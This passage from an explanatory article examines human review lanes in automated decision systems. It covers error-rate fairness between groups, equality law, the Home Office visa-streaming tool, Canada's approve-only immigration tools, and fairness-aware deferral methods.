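If reviewers are equally accurate for both groups, reviewing the 10% band reduces the number of mistakes about group B from 75 to 30. But the original 75 are all false approvals, while some or all of the 30 may be false declines. A group's whole-system error can therefore fall while more of its creditworthy members are refused. The lender still gains by avoiding bad loans, and some applicants avoid debts they could not repay.

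The accuracy gained by making applicants wait for review can also differ between groups. Compared with having no review lane, the wide lane prevents one mistake for every six reviews of group B's applicants and one for every seven of group A's. If reviewers are wrong twice as often about group B, preventing one mistake in that group takes 13 reviews. Members of group B would then be twice as likely as members of group A to wait, and each review would prevent about half as many mistakes.

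### Two-track treatment and UK equality law

A model may be less certain about one of two equally creditworthy people because it had less data on that person's group. That person is then more likely to go to manual review, wait longer and depend on the judgement of a particular loan officer. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that differences in treatment like these could be unlawful in the UK.

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. According to the paper, using an uncertainty threshold is probably not direct discrimination. A model can be uncertain for many reasons, including missing data and conflicting information, so uncertainty is not a close enough stand-in for race or sex.

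Indirect discrimination is the greater legal risk. It can occur when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The paper argues that sending a group to a slower, less consistent process more often is enough of a disadvantage to meet this test.

The rule is still lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender could say its aim is to prevent wrongful refusals, but it would need evidence that human review does so. It would also have to explain why it could not use a less harmful method, such as recalibrating its scores. The invented lender would find this argument harder to make about the 10% band, where review creates the risk of wrongful refusal.

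#### Hiding the prediction or adding a warning

*Unequal Uncertainty* compares two ways of handling an uncertain prediction when a person makes the decision. Selective abstention hides the prediction from the reviewer, while selective friction shows it next to a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty.

The paper favors friction on legal grounds. Under friction, a person who has seen the model's prediction decides every applicant's case, so uncertain cases have no separate track. The reviewer can also use any useful information in the prediction. But the paper leaves open whether friction leads to better decisions.

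A yellow-flag warning could do harm if it prompts the lender to refuse an applicant the model leans towards approving. If this happens more often to members of one group, the warning hurts the people it was supposed to help. The paper supports this concern by citing research by Angelova and colleagues as a study of lenders' overrides. That research was about judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial, so it is weaker evidence about lending than the paper suggests.

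Unreliable predictions made people's decisions less accurate in the wildlife-camera and hospital experiments. A lender would need to test whether a yellow flag prevents this.

In a three-lane system, the choice between abstention and friction also has little effect on waiting times. *Unequal Uncertainty* considers systems in which a person decides every case. The invented lender decides two-thirds of its cases automatically, so the people it sends to review would still wait longer than the rest, whether or not the reviewer could see their scores.

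Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards, including ways to contest a decision and get a person to intervene. These safeguards do not apply to decisions with "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation may have an incentive to add a reviewer who does little more than approve the software's recommendations.

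Adding a human reviewer could increase the organisation's risk under the Equality Act if the reviewer treats groups differently. To discourage token reviews, the paper recommends recording how uncertain the model was, whether a flag appeared, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed.

### The Home Office's red, amber and green visa tool

In 2015, the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, introduced software that rated visa applications green, amber or red by perceived risk. People made all the decisions, so in a sense every application was in the review lane, but the rating affected how much attention each one received.

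The table shows figures for visit visas at the Home Office's centre in Croydon, south London. They come from *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) by David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. The grant rates are for January and February 2017.

| Rating | Applications | Share granted | Decisions expected per officer per day |
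|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 49% | 25 |

Under the targets, officers had three times as long for a red application as for a green one. They also did more checks on red and amber applications, which could include phoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor in the UK.

Bolt warned that officers might give too much weight to evidence that agreed with the rating, a form of confirmation bias. The checking system could reinforce this, because managers had to check decisions that went against the rating, such as approval of a red application, but not decisions that followed it. Bolt saw a risk that the software would become "a de facto decision-making tool".

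The grant rates alone cannot show whether seeing a red rating made officers more likely to refuse an application. If the ratings accurately identified weak applications, officers would have refused more of the red ones even without seeing the rating. The Home Office could have separated the two effects by hiding the rating from officers for a random sample of applications.

The Home Office strongly rejected the 2017 concern. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) later found that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. Inspectors were less sure that officers considered each green application on its merits, because staff said that Croydon granted 99.5% of them. Officers had high daily targets, and managers had little time to check their decisions. The green route may have worked much like an auto-approve lane, even though a person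 made each decision.

#### Nationality and the legal challenge

Nationality was one factor in the rating. The Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, but lets a minister authorise closer examination of applicants from listed countries. Applicants with a listed nationality automatically got a red rating, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

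A nationality could go on the list if it was associated with many "adverse events". These included overstaying a visa and working without permission, but also having a visa application refused. Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, which brought a legal challenge, argued that this created a vicious circle in which red ratings led to more refusals, and the refusals helped keep the nationality on the list.

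The Home Office (2020) said in its response to the 2020 inspection that the software combined the nationality list with other criteria. It declined to publish more details because applicants could use them to manipulate the system and because publication could damage relations with other countries. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency* reports that Bolt thought secrecy would "fuel concerns about bias and poor practice".

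In August 2020, the Home Office stopped using the tool while it redesigned the process. It denied that the tool was discriminatory. No court decided whether the ratings were unlawful, because the Home Office withdrew the tool before the case reached a hearing.

#### The replacement

The Home Office's new system sorted applications by complexity. Staff first checked four criteria: previous travel or residence in certain countries, the cost of the trip compared with the applicant's income, steady employment, and a planned stay of less than a month. An application that met at least three was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The others went to a more senior officer.

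The Home Office brought the nationality list back in October 2021 and introduced a partly automated version of the system the following month. David Neal, then the chief inspector, examined how the system was working in December 2022 and January 2023 and found 41 risk profiles that sent applications to the complex route (*An inspection of visit visa operations*, 2023). The profiles covered 21 nationalities, and each combined nationality with other characteristics.

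Some profiles were still very broad. Only about 6% of the people who matched one of them had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. Inspectors thought the Home Office should have narrowed this profile. They also could not see how the profile would reduce the risk, because it included no instruction to make any particular check. The Home Office replied that sending the application to a more senior officer was itself extra scrutiny.

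Applicants on the complex route waited longer, although they paid the same standard fee. The table covers applications from around the world that the Home Office received on 1 November 2022.

| Route | Applications | Decided within 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 92% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 30% |

Some complex applications would take longer under any system, but the Home Office also had trouble finding enough trained senior officers, so part of the delay came from how it staffed the two routes. Its equality assessments had predicted that the routing would have little effect on service. Neal rejected this because the department's own figures clearly showed the delays.

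The inspectors found less evidence that routing affected the decisions themselves. In 81 of 100 sampled applications, they were completely satisfied that it had not. In the other 19, the officer had written in the notes that they took the route into account. Officers explained that this was standard wording, and several said they ignored the routing.

This is only moderately reassuring, because people may not notice their own confirmation bias and it may not show in a case file. The sample also could not show whether officers were equally accurate for different nationalities, because the inspectors did not know what each applicant would do after arriving in the UK.

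Neal concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law. However, ten of the 45 equality assessments for the risk profiles were overdue for review, and some staff had added rules of their own. At one centre, officers had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker. The official policy did not require this, and the inspectors could not establish that it had a legal basis.

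## Can the routing rule be changed to make errors fairer?

A lender can change its routing rule to make some error rates equal between groups, but usually not all of them at once. Most methods equalise error rates only among the automatic decisions. Most also require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which raises legal problems.

### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

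Four rates matter here. Two describe how reliable the decisions are: the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and the share of approved applicants who repay. The false-positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses, and the false-negative rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves.

If one group has a higher default rate and the scores are calibrated, its members have higher risk scores on average. With a shared cut-off, the lender therefore tends to refuse a larger share of that group's creditworthy applicants and approve a smaller share of its defaulters than in the other group. The lender could shift the cut-offs to make each of these error rates the same in both groups, but then approvals and refusals would not be equally reliable in both.

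Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved versions of this result in 2016 and 2017. Chouldechova's version follows from an identity. If p is a group's default rate and v is the share of its refusals that are right, then:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false-negative rate)

If two groups have the same v and false-negative rate but different p, their false-positive rates must also differ, unless the lender never refuses anyone wrongly. Suppose two groups have 2,000 applicants each, with default rates of 10% and 20%. In both groups, the lender refuses half the applicants who would default, and 80% of the people it refuses would have defaulted. It wrongly refuses 25 of the 1,800 creditworthy people in the first group (1.4%) and 50 of the 1,600 in the second (3.1%).

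This result does not explain the invented lender's group gap, because both groups have a default rate of 12%. The gap comes from one group's less informative scores. But equal default rates do not guarantee equal reliability. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two groups with equal default rates and calibrated scores, where one group's scores are more informative. In that example, even separate cut-offs for each group cannot make both approvals and refusals equally reliable across the groups.

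### What withholding some decisions makes possible

Canetti and colleagues showed that a review lane lets a lender make approvals equally reliable in both groups, and refusals too, by using two cut-offs for each group. With a more elaborate rule, the lender can equalise all four rates. In both cases, the equality holds only among the automatic decisions.

The elaborate rule sends a random share of cases at each score to review, with the shares set so that the remaining cases have the same mix of scores in both groups. Because the scores are calibrated, the remaining cases also have the same default rate in both groups. Applying the same rule to both groups, such as a single cut-off, then produces the same four rates in each.

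The table applies one version of this rule to the invented lender. At each score, the lender automatically decides the smaller of the two groups' shares and reviews the rest.

| Risk score | Share of group A | Share of group B | Share of each group decided automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65.6% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 20.6% | 37.5% | 20.6% |
| 30% | 5.0% | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
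| 90% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 74.1% |

Both groups have a review share of 25.9%, and with a single cut-off at 28.6%, both have an automatic-lane error of 10.2%. But reviewers receive 1,650 of group A's safest applicants and 420 of its riskiest, whom the software handles well, while the software decides all 600 of group A's applicants in the 30% and 60% bands. The software makes 756 wrong decisions, compared with 415 under the ordinary narrow lane, which sends only 9.3% of cases to review.

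Canetti and colleagues found a similar pattern in COMPAS reoffending data on 5,278 black and white defendants. When they equalised all four rates, the cases they sent to review mostly had very high or very low scores. When they equalised only the reliability of the two decisions, they sent fewer cases to review, under 20%, and these had scores in the middle of the scale. But the resulting rule was much stricter for black defendants.

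#### The catch

A routing rule can equalise error rates among automatic decisions while sending one group to review far more often than another. In one of the COMPAS tests, Canetti and colleagues equalised all four rates by withholding decisions on about two-thirds of the white defendants and none of the black ones. In another, they withheld decisions only on black defendants, about 60% of them. In a third version, they withheld decisions on about a quarter of each group.

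The invented lender could also equalise all four rates, while keeping most of its wide lane, by sending 383 of group A's 500 riskiest applicants to review. Refusals would then make up the same share of automatic decisions in both groups, and automatic-lane error would be 2.2% for each. But 54% of group B would still be in the review lane, compared with 33% of group A. If reviewers were only as accurate as the software on the 383 extra cases, the gap in whole-system error would still be 1.5 points.

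When default rates differ, the incompatibility returns once reviewers decide the remaining cases, because the fairness measures then cover every applicant. Canetti and colleagues therefore do not claim that their method makes the whole process fair. They suggest that people might accept it as fair if the reviewers never made mistakes, which is a demanding condition.

The measured error rate also depends on how an auditor counts the reviewed cases. Suppose software refuses half of a group's creditworthy applicants. If it approves the other half, the false-positive rate is 50%. If it sends them to review instead, the rate among automatic decisions is 100%, although the software has refused the same people. Dividing by all creditworthy applicants would give 50% both times, but this counts every review as a correct decision.

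### Controlling the review share or the error rate in each group

One response to the catch is to fix each group's review share in advance, as Nicolas Schreuder and Evgenii Chzhen do in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021). Their method adjusts the scores of an existing model and chooses separate cut-offs for each group. The aim is to find the most accurate rule that meets the chosen review shares and approves the same proportion of each group's automatically decided cases. A lender could choose the same review share for both groups.

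The adjustment needs only past applications, not their outcomes, so a lender can use it even if it never learns what happened to the people it refused. In tests on census and German credit data, sending a moderate share of cases to human review largely removed the loss of accuracy that equalising approval rates usually causes. But groups with equal approval rates can still have different error rates, and the method cannot make the reviewers accurate or fair.

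Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021) control errors more directly in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*. Their method, fairness-adjusted selective inference (FASI), limits the share of a given kind of decision that is wrong in each group. For approvals, it gives every applicant an "R-value", which is roughly the default rate if the lender approved that applicant and everyone in the same group with an equal or better score. FASI estimates this rate from past cases in the group with known outcomes. The lender approves applicants whose R-value is below its limit for defaults.

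The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model sends more cases to review. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble past ones, and the limit holds on average, so a particular batch can exceed it.

Suppose the invented lender wants no more than 4% of the people it automatically approves in either group to default. Applicants with a risk score of 10% have an R-value of 3.9% in group A and 5.6% in group B, where fewer people have very low scores. The lender would therefore automatically approve all 1,650 of these applicants in group A and send all 750 in group B to review. Compared with the narrow lane, this would raise the share of group B sent to review from 17% to 54% and leave group A's at 8%.

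Rava and colleagues tested FASI on 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data, with limits from 15% to 30% on the share of predicted reoffenders who did not reoffend. An ordinary method met each limit overall, but its error rate was above the limit for defendants who were not black and below it for black defendants. FASI brought both groups' error rates close to the limit with almost no increase in the share of cases sent to review. In 1994 census data, it fixed a similar problem for women, though some limits required slightly more review.

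These results cover broad groups. In Sydney Business Insights' *Fairness control for risky artificial intelligence decision making*, Bradley Rava says the method does not suit every situation and suggests considering alternatives when there are fairness concerns within a minority group. For example, a limit on the error rate for women as a whole could be met even if the rate among older women were much higher.

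### Deciding borderline cases by group

In 2012, Faisal Kamiran and colleagues proposed reject option classification. Within a band around the cut-off, the method gives favourable decisions to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group, according to AIF360's *RejectOptionClassification*, the documentation for an open-source version. Despite its name, it sends nobody to review. The method is based on the idea that discrimination is most likely to affect close decisions.

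If the invented lender did this throughout the 30% and 60% bands, it would approve all 330 people in group B, 129 of whom would default. It would refuse all 600 in group A, 360 of whom would repay. That would be 489 mistakes, compared with 186 if reviewers decided the same 930 cases.

The user sets a limit on a measure such as the difference in approval rates, and the software searches for a band that meets it. In the original tests on real datasets, the method outperformed earlier ones, especially when the permitted difference was small. But a lender with capable reviewers would usually do better to let them decide the cases in that band, since they can look for new evidence about each applicant.

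### Including the reviewers' errors

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dealt with this by adding a fairness penalty to learning to defer. They calculate both the loss and the penalty from the final decisions, including those that people make:

total loss = whole-system loss + α × ½ × (gap in false-positive rates + gap in false-negative rates)

A larger α puts more weight on fairness. The method assumes that the system has data on each person's group. The simpler version tries 1,000 combinations of cut-offs, with a separate pair for each group, and keeps the best.

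Madras and colleagues tested the approach on COMPAS and health insurance data, with simulated reviewers. The approach balanced accuracy and fairness better than a method that ignored the reviewers' errors. When the reviewers were strongly biased, the system learned to send them a different share of cases from each of the two groups to counteract the bias. In another test, where the reviewers were less reliable on one subgroup, the system sent them fewer cases from that subgroup.

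These simulated reviewers had an unrealistic advantage. In the COMPAS tests, the researchers told them whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, which is part of the answer the reviewers were trying to predict. The tests show that a system can adapt to its reviewers' strengths and weaknesses, but they provide little evidence of how large the benefit would be with real people.

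Charusaie and Samadi derived a more general rule that can handle several requirements, such as a cap on reviews and a limit on the gap in false-negative rates. For each case, it compares the three options (approve, decline or review) by calculating:

probability that the option gives the right answer − k × the option's contribution to the gap

The system chooses the option with the highest result. A second requirement adds another term with its own weight. The weights usually produce different cut-offs for each group, and whether a case goes to review also depends on the reviewer's likely decision. Finding the right weight is straightforward for one requirement, but the method needs an exhaustive search when there are several. The proof that its results carry over to new data covers only the case of one requirement.

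Charusaie and Samadi tested their rule on 1,000 COMPAS cases with real human judgements. It could achieve smaller differences between white and non-white defendants in the share predicted to reoffend than the method of Madras and colleagues and another baseline. It did not necessarily improve accuracy when fairness was not a requirement. A larger test used census data and a simulated expert who was right for 85% of white people and 60% of others. The gaps in error rates stayed within the chosen limits on new data.

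### Methods that use group labels only in training

A lender may have group labels for some past cases but not for new applicants. Bu, Lee and colleagues, whose 2021 work on precision gaps is discussed above, developed a training method for this situation based on sufficiency. A model's internal summary of a case is sufficient if also knowing the person's group would not help predict the outcome. The method penalises summaries that are not sufficient. In tests on four datasets, it narrowed the gaps in precision across different review shares.

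Sufficiency can also apply to the decisions themselves, meaning that approvals and refusals are equally reliable in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* gives an algorithm for finding the most accurate rule of this kind from a calibrated score. The rule has no review lane, and it makes some decisions at random, which would be hard to explain to a refused applicant.

In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each patient group. Another model takes each new image as input and selects one of these models, a clinician, or a combination of their answers. It does not receive the patient's sex, age or race.

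The researchers tested the system on skin photographs, mammograms and two sets of chest X-rays. They scored each method on its accuracy across all review shares, with a deduction for differences between groups. The new system beat the next best method on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 1.6 points out of 100. The clinicians were simulated, and their errors did not depend on how difficult an image was, though real clinicians would probably make more mistakes on difficult images.

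Even without the label, the system's choices reflected group differences. When it chose a model trained on one sex for a skin photograph, the choice matched the patient's sex about 70% of the time, so it had evidently detected some signs of sex in the images. The mismatches did little harm because each model also worked fairly well on the other sex.

| Method | What it tries to equalise | Which decisions count | When it needs group labels | Main test result |
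|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cut-offs per group (Canetti and colleagues) | Reliability of approvals and refusals | Automatic | At decision | Under 20% of COMPAS cases reviewed |
| Matching the mix of scores (Canetti and colleagues) | All four rates | Automatic | At decision | About 25–36% of COMPAS cases reviewed |
| Fixed review shares (Schreuder and Chzhen) | Approval rates | Automatic | At decision | Little loss of accuracy with moderate review |
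| FASI (Rava and colleagues) | Share of wrong decisions of one kind | Automatic | At decision | Both COMPAS groups close to the limit |
| Borderline cases by group (Kamiran and colleagues) | Usually approval rates | All, with no review | At decision | Outperformed earlier methods |
| Fairness penalty (Madras and colleagues) | False-positive and false-negative rates | Whole system | At decision | Better balance, with simulated reviewers |
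| Several requirements (Charusaie and Samadi) | The user's choice | Whole system | At decision | Smaller gaps, with real human judgements |
| Sufficiency (Bu and colleagues) | Reliability of decisions | Automatic | In training | Smaller precision gaps |
| A model for each group (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy | Whole system | In training | Best on four datasets, with simulated clinicians |

Three of the nine methods take the reviewers' decisions into account, and only one of those three was tested with real human judgements. This matters more to a lender than the small differences in performance between methods, because reviewers make most of the mistakes when the review lane is wide.

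### Is it fair to use different cut-offs for different groups?

With a 4% limit under FASI, two people with the same 10% risk of default would get different treatment. The one in group A would get a loan immediately, while the one in group B would have to wait for a reviewer, who might refuse the loan. One objection is that the lender is treating the second person worse because of their group.

Defenders of separate cut-offs for each group reply that a shared cut-off is not neutral either. Canetti and colleagues point out that turning a score into a yes or no discards different information in each group, so group membership can matter again even if the scores are calibrated. In Rava and colleagues' simulation of mortgage lending, removing gender from the model widened the gap in error rates between men and women.

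This reply is weak in the FASI example, because most of the people in group B who lose their automatic approval would have repaid. A similar limit on wrong refusals would be easier to defend, because it would give people a review instead of an automatic refusal. Different cut-offs also make more sense if reviewers are much more accurate for one group, because the value of a review then differs between groups.

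Rava and colleagues acknowledge that different cut-offs could look discriminatory, and prefer to adjust the scores and apply one cut-off to everyone. This is simpler for staff, but applicants get the same decisions as they would with different cut-offs on the original scores, so a court would be unlikely to see much difference between the two methods.

#### The law in the US, UK and EU

US law leaves lenders little room to use different cut-offs for different groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction, which presumably includes the choice between instant approval and a slower review. The rules under the Act also generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex, except for purposes such as monitoring mortgage lending. Age is a partial exception, since a statistically sound scoring system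 can use age if being older does not count against an applicant.

The Act allows special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but these have their own conditions and do not give lenders a general right to adjust cut-offs. In employment, Congress has explicitly barred US employers since 1991 from using different cut-off scores on job tests because of race or sex.

In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began moving to drop disparate-impact claims, which concern neutral policies with unequal effects, from its rules under the Act. This reduces the legal pressure on lenders to narrow gaps between groups, but it does not make race-specific cut-offs lawful, because they explicitly treat applicants differently by race.

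In the UK, setting different cut-offs by race or sex would probably be direct discrimination if it put someone at a disadvantage. A lender generally cannot justify this by pointing to a good aim, although it can justify age discrimination this way. However, the Equality Act permits "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. A lender might use this to defend extra reviews for people it would otherwise refuse, but it would have more trouble defending reviews that replace instant approvals.

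EU directives also ban race and sex discrimination in access to services, but allow some positive action. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of statistics. The case was about prices, but it suggests that statistical evidence alone would not justify sex-specific cut-offs.

A legally safer approach is to use group data only for testing. The lender can try several pairs of cut-offs on past cases, measure each group's overall error across automatic and human decisions, and then apply one pair to everyone. If its reviewers are about equally accurate for both groups, a wider review lane can narrow the gap in error between the groups without using anyone's group to decide their case.

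## Why do some systems automate approvals but not refusals?

Some organisations let software approve applications but require a person to make every refusal. They reason that a wrong refusal harms the applicant, while a wrong approval mostly harms the institution. A person can also ask for a missing document or an explanation before refusing.

The balance of harm between wrong approvals and wrong refusals varies between systems. In breast screening, the equivalent of an automatic approval is clearing an exam, and a mistake can leave a woman with an undetected cancer. A borrower wrongly approved for a loan may end up in debt. In Britain, DWP can reclaim Universal Credit overpayments even when its own error caused them. The case for automating only approvals is stronger for decisions such as family visas, where a wrong refusal can keep a couple apart.

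### What it would cost the invented lender

With its wide review lane, the invented lender automatically refuses the 520 people in the 90% band, 52 of whom would have repaid. Reviewing all 520 at $60 each would cost $31,200, or $600 for each of the 52, even if reviewers found every one of them. The lender loses only $400 in profit on a wrong refusal, so reviewing this band makes sense only if the lender values the harm to a wrongly refused applicant at $200 or more.

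The cost of a wrong refusal needed to justify a review rises steeply as risk scores get worse. By the cost rule, reviewing someone with a risk score of 99% is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal costs more than $6,000. A lender that reviews everyone it might refuse therefore either assigns a very high cost to wrong refusals or believes it owes each person a human decision, whatever their score.

Reviewers could also increase whole-system error. Of the 520 people, 468 would default and 52 would repay. Even if reviewers approved all 52 who would repay, error would rise if they also approved more than 52 (about 11%) of the 468 who would default.

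The change would hardly help group B, because only 20 of the 520 people and two of the 52 wrong refusals are in that group. It also would not affect the auto-approve lane, where creditworthy applicants in group A get an instant loan more often than those in group B.

### What Canada's tools approve

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has used approve-only tools since 2018. Most of them approve only eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the programme's requirements. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers matters such as security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. According to IRCC, the officer can also overturn the tool's approval of eligibility.

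A report by the House of Commons Committee on Citizenship and Immigration describes one such system, used for visitor visas. It first applies rules written by experienced officers, which send complex cases, such as applicants with a criminal conviction, to an officer. A second set of rules, derived by machine learning from thousands of past decisions, sorts the rest into three tiers. Only the simplest tier gets automatic approval of eligibility. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), this tier can include people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, and assessing eligibility takes 87% less time.

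The table shows how the tools spread. Most of the dates come from IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), and the last column from IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

| Start | Applications | Who or what produced the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Visitor visas from China and India (other countries from January 2022) | Officers and machine learning |
| Spring 2021 | Spouses and partners already in Canada | Officers and machine learning |
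| October 2022 | Visitor records, which let visitors stay longer | Officers and machine learning |
| Late 2022 | Private sponsors of refugees (the sponsor's part only) | Officers |
| September 2023 | Work permit extensions and post-graduation work permits | Officers |
| November 2023 | International Experience Canada work permits | Officers |
| May 2024 | Spouses and partners overseas | Officers and machine learning |

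In November 2025, the department released an impact assessment of a similar tool for study permit extensions, according to Canada's Open Government Portal. In two other programmes, electronic travel authorisations and an emergency scheme for Ukrainians, software goes further and makes the final approval in some cases.

The ban on automatic refusals is the department's own policy. Canada's immigration law allows automated systems to make decisions, and the government's rules for systems with a moderate impact do not require direct human involvement.

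IRCC also uses a fraud detection tool, introduced in 2023, that finds patterns in confirmed fraud cases. Staff use these patterns to choose new applications for extra verification. IRCC does not pass the tool's output directly to the officers who decide those applications, so the tool cannot recommend a refusal to them, but it can affect how closely IRCC checks an applicant's documents.

### Would officers have approved the same people?

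International Experience Canada gives work permits to people aged 18 to 35, many of them on working holidays. Before launching its tool for this programme, IRCC ran it on applications that officers had already decided. IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus* reports the results.

| Year | Cases the tool would approve | Share that officers had approved | Cases the tool would leave to officers | Share that officers had approved |
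|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37,197 | 100% | 42,942 | 81% |
| 2022 | 34,232 | All but five cases | 36,501 | 87% |

This is strong evidence that the tool selects people whom officers would approve. Officers refused 6.7% of the 2022 cases, so a random selection of 34,232 would have included about 2,300 refusals instead of five. The officers decided these cases before the tool existed, so its output could not have influenced them.

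However, the test measures agreement with officers, and officers can be wrong. Suppose officers had been too strict with applicants from one country, and the tool's rules reflected this. The tool would approve few people from that country, but officers would have approved those few as well, so the tool would still pass. The test checks the people the tool approves, so it gives little information about those the tool should have approved but did not. Gideon Christian warned the parliamentary committee that an algorithm trained on biased decisions would repeat the bias and make it harder to identify.

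The department also checks its tools after launch. For visitor visas, officers reviewed 10% of applications in the simplest tier each day, according to the House of Commons Committee on Citizenship and Immigration. For International Experience Canada, staff fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a similar check for the work permit tools, which monitors whether officers make the same positive decisions as the tools.

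The peer review and the impact assessment describe these checks but give no results. The figures for 2019 and 2022 therefore show that the rules worked on past cases, but not how they have worked since. Useful results would include how often officers disagreed with a sampled approval, and whether they knew the tool had approved it.

### Do the other applicants lose out?

In the impact assessment for the work permit tools, IRCC argued that the tools do not cause negative impacts because they only approve eligibility. An audit of the similar tool for spouses and partners in Canada gives reason to doubt this. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) found that applications with automatic approval of eligibility took 7.7 months on average, compared with 9.5 months for the others. The department had finished 67% of the applications with automatic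 approval of eligibility and 51% of the others.

Some of the difference is probably unavoidable, because the applications that go to officers tend to be more complex. But the department had planned to use the time saved on routine cases to speed up the rest. The auditors found that it had neither monitored whether this happened nor moved enough staff to the manual cases. It knew those cases were falling behind as it tried to meet higher admission targets.

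IRCC responded in *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023) that its tools neither put applications on hold nor prioritise routine ones. This defence is limited because officers finalise a fixed number of permanent residence applications each year to meet the targets. If routine cases are ready sooner, they can take places that would otherwise have gone to more complicated ones.

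The department also said that it could not make the waiting times equal because some cases need more documents or checks with other agencies. It promised to look into whether extra staff could reduce the gap. Neither the audit nor the response compares the waiting times for manual cases with how long the same cases would have taken without the tool, which would be the most informative comparison.

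#### Who gets the faster route

The delays varied by nationality. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea got automatic approval more often than average and received faster decisions. The auditors accepted that conditions in some countries could make cases more complex, but the department had not examined how much of the delay this explained.

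In International Experience Canada, by contrast, every application from South Korea and Taiwan goes to an officer, because these applicants need a medical exam first. IRCC says that if people miss out on faster approval because of their nationality, the cause is the programme's requirements rather than the tool. The cause matters for deciding what to change, but applicants wait just as long either way.

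The choice of percentages can also hide a gap between groups. The department reported that women made up 48% of the automatic group and 54% of the manual group in its 2023 test data, and described the gender profiles as very similar. The same figures mean that 30% of women and 35% of men would have got automatic approval. The 2019 and 2022 data showed almost no gap, so the 2023 result may not reflect a lasting pattern, but a department monitoring access should calculate the share of each group that gets automatic approval.

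Approving some applicants faster is not necessarily unfair to the rest, because the time saved on routine cases may shorten everyone's wait, including for applicants who never get automatic approval. But if the number of places is fixed and staff are not reassigned, faster approval for one group can mean a longer wait for another.

### Can a reviewer ignore the missing approval?

The department trains its officers not to treat a missing approval as a reason to refuse. Its user manual for the work permit tools also says that the groups are administrative and offer "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level".

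This claim is hard to accept statistically. In the 2022 test data, officers had refused 13% of the cases that the tool would leave to them and almost none of the others. The impact assessment also lists known admissibility concerns among the criteria for sorting applications. An officer who knows only that a case was not automatically approved therefore has some reason to think refusal is more likely.

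It makes sense to tell officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign. They can usually see the relevant facts in the file, such as a long stay abroad that means the applicant needs another police certificate. An officer who weighs that fact and also holds the missing approval against the applicant is counting the same evidence twice. Most applicants in the manual group also deserve approval, at least by the officers' own standards.

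It is less clear whether officers follow the instruction. The data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry who did the peer review were mainly concerned about the opposite error, that officers might check admissibility less strictly because the tool has approved eligibility. In its reply, IRCC acknowledged this risk and the risk of more refusals among the other applicants. It relies on training and random checks, and it keeps the sorting rules out of the user manual.

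A stronger test would mix unmarked routine cases into the officers' ordinary queue. If officers refused more of these than they had before the tool existed, a case's presence in the queue might be making them suspicious. DWP's practice of giving caseworkers a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases reduces the same problem.

Removing an auto-decline lane can strengthen the signal. In the invented lender's wide review lane, 18% of applicants ought to be refused. Adding the 90% band to that lane would raise this to 28%, so a creditworthy applicant would share the queue with many more people who would default. A reviewer who judged applicants partly by who else was in the queue would be harder on that applicant, even though the policy was meant to protect people from wrongful refusal.

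### What must a person do for a refusal to count as human?

Laws that require human involvement have to deal with reviewers who add little to the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, warns that people may approve a computer's recommendation because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case, or because they want to limit their own responsibility.

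#### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article also covers approvals, but people seldom have a reason to challenge one.

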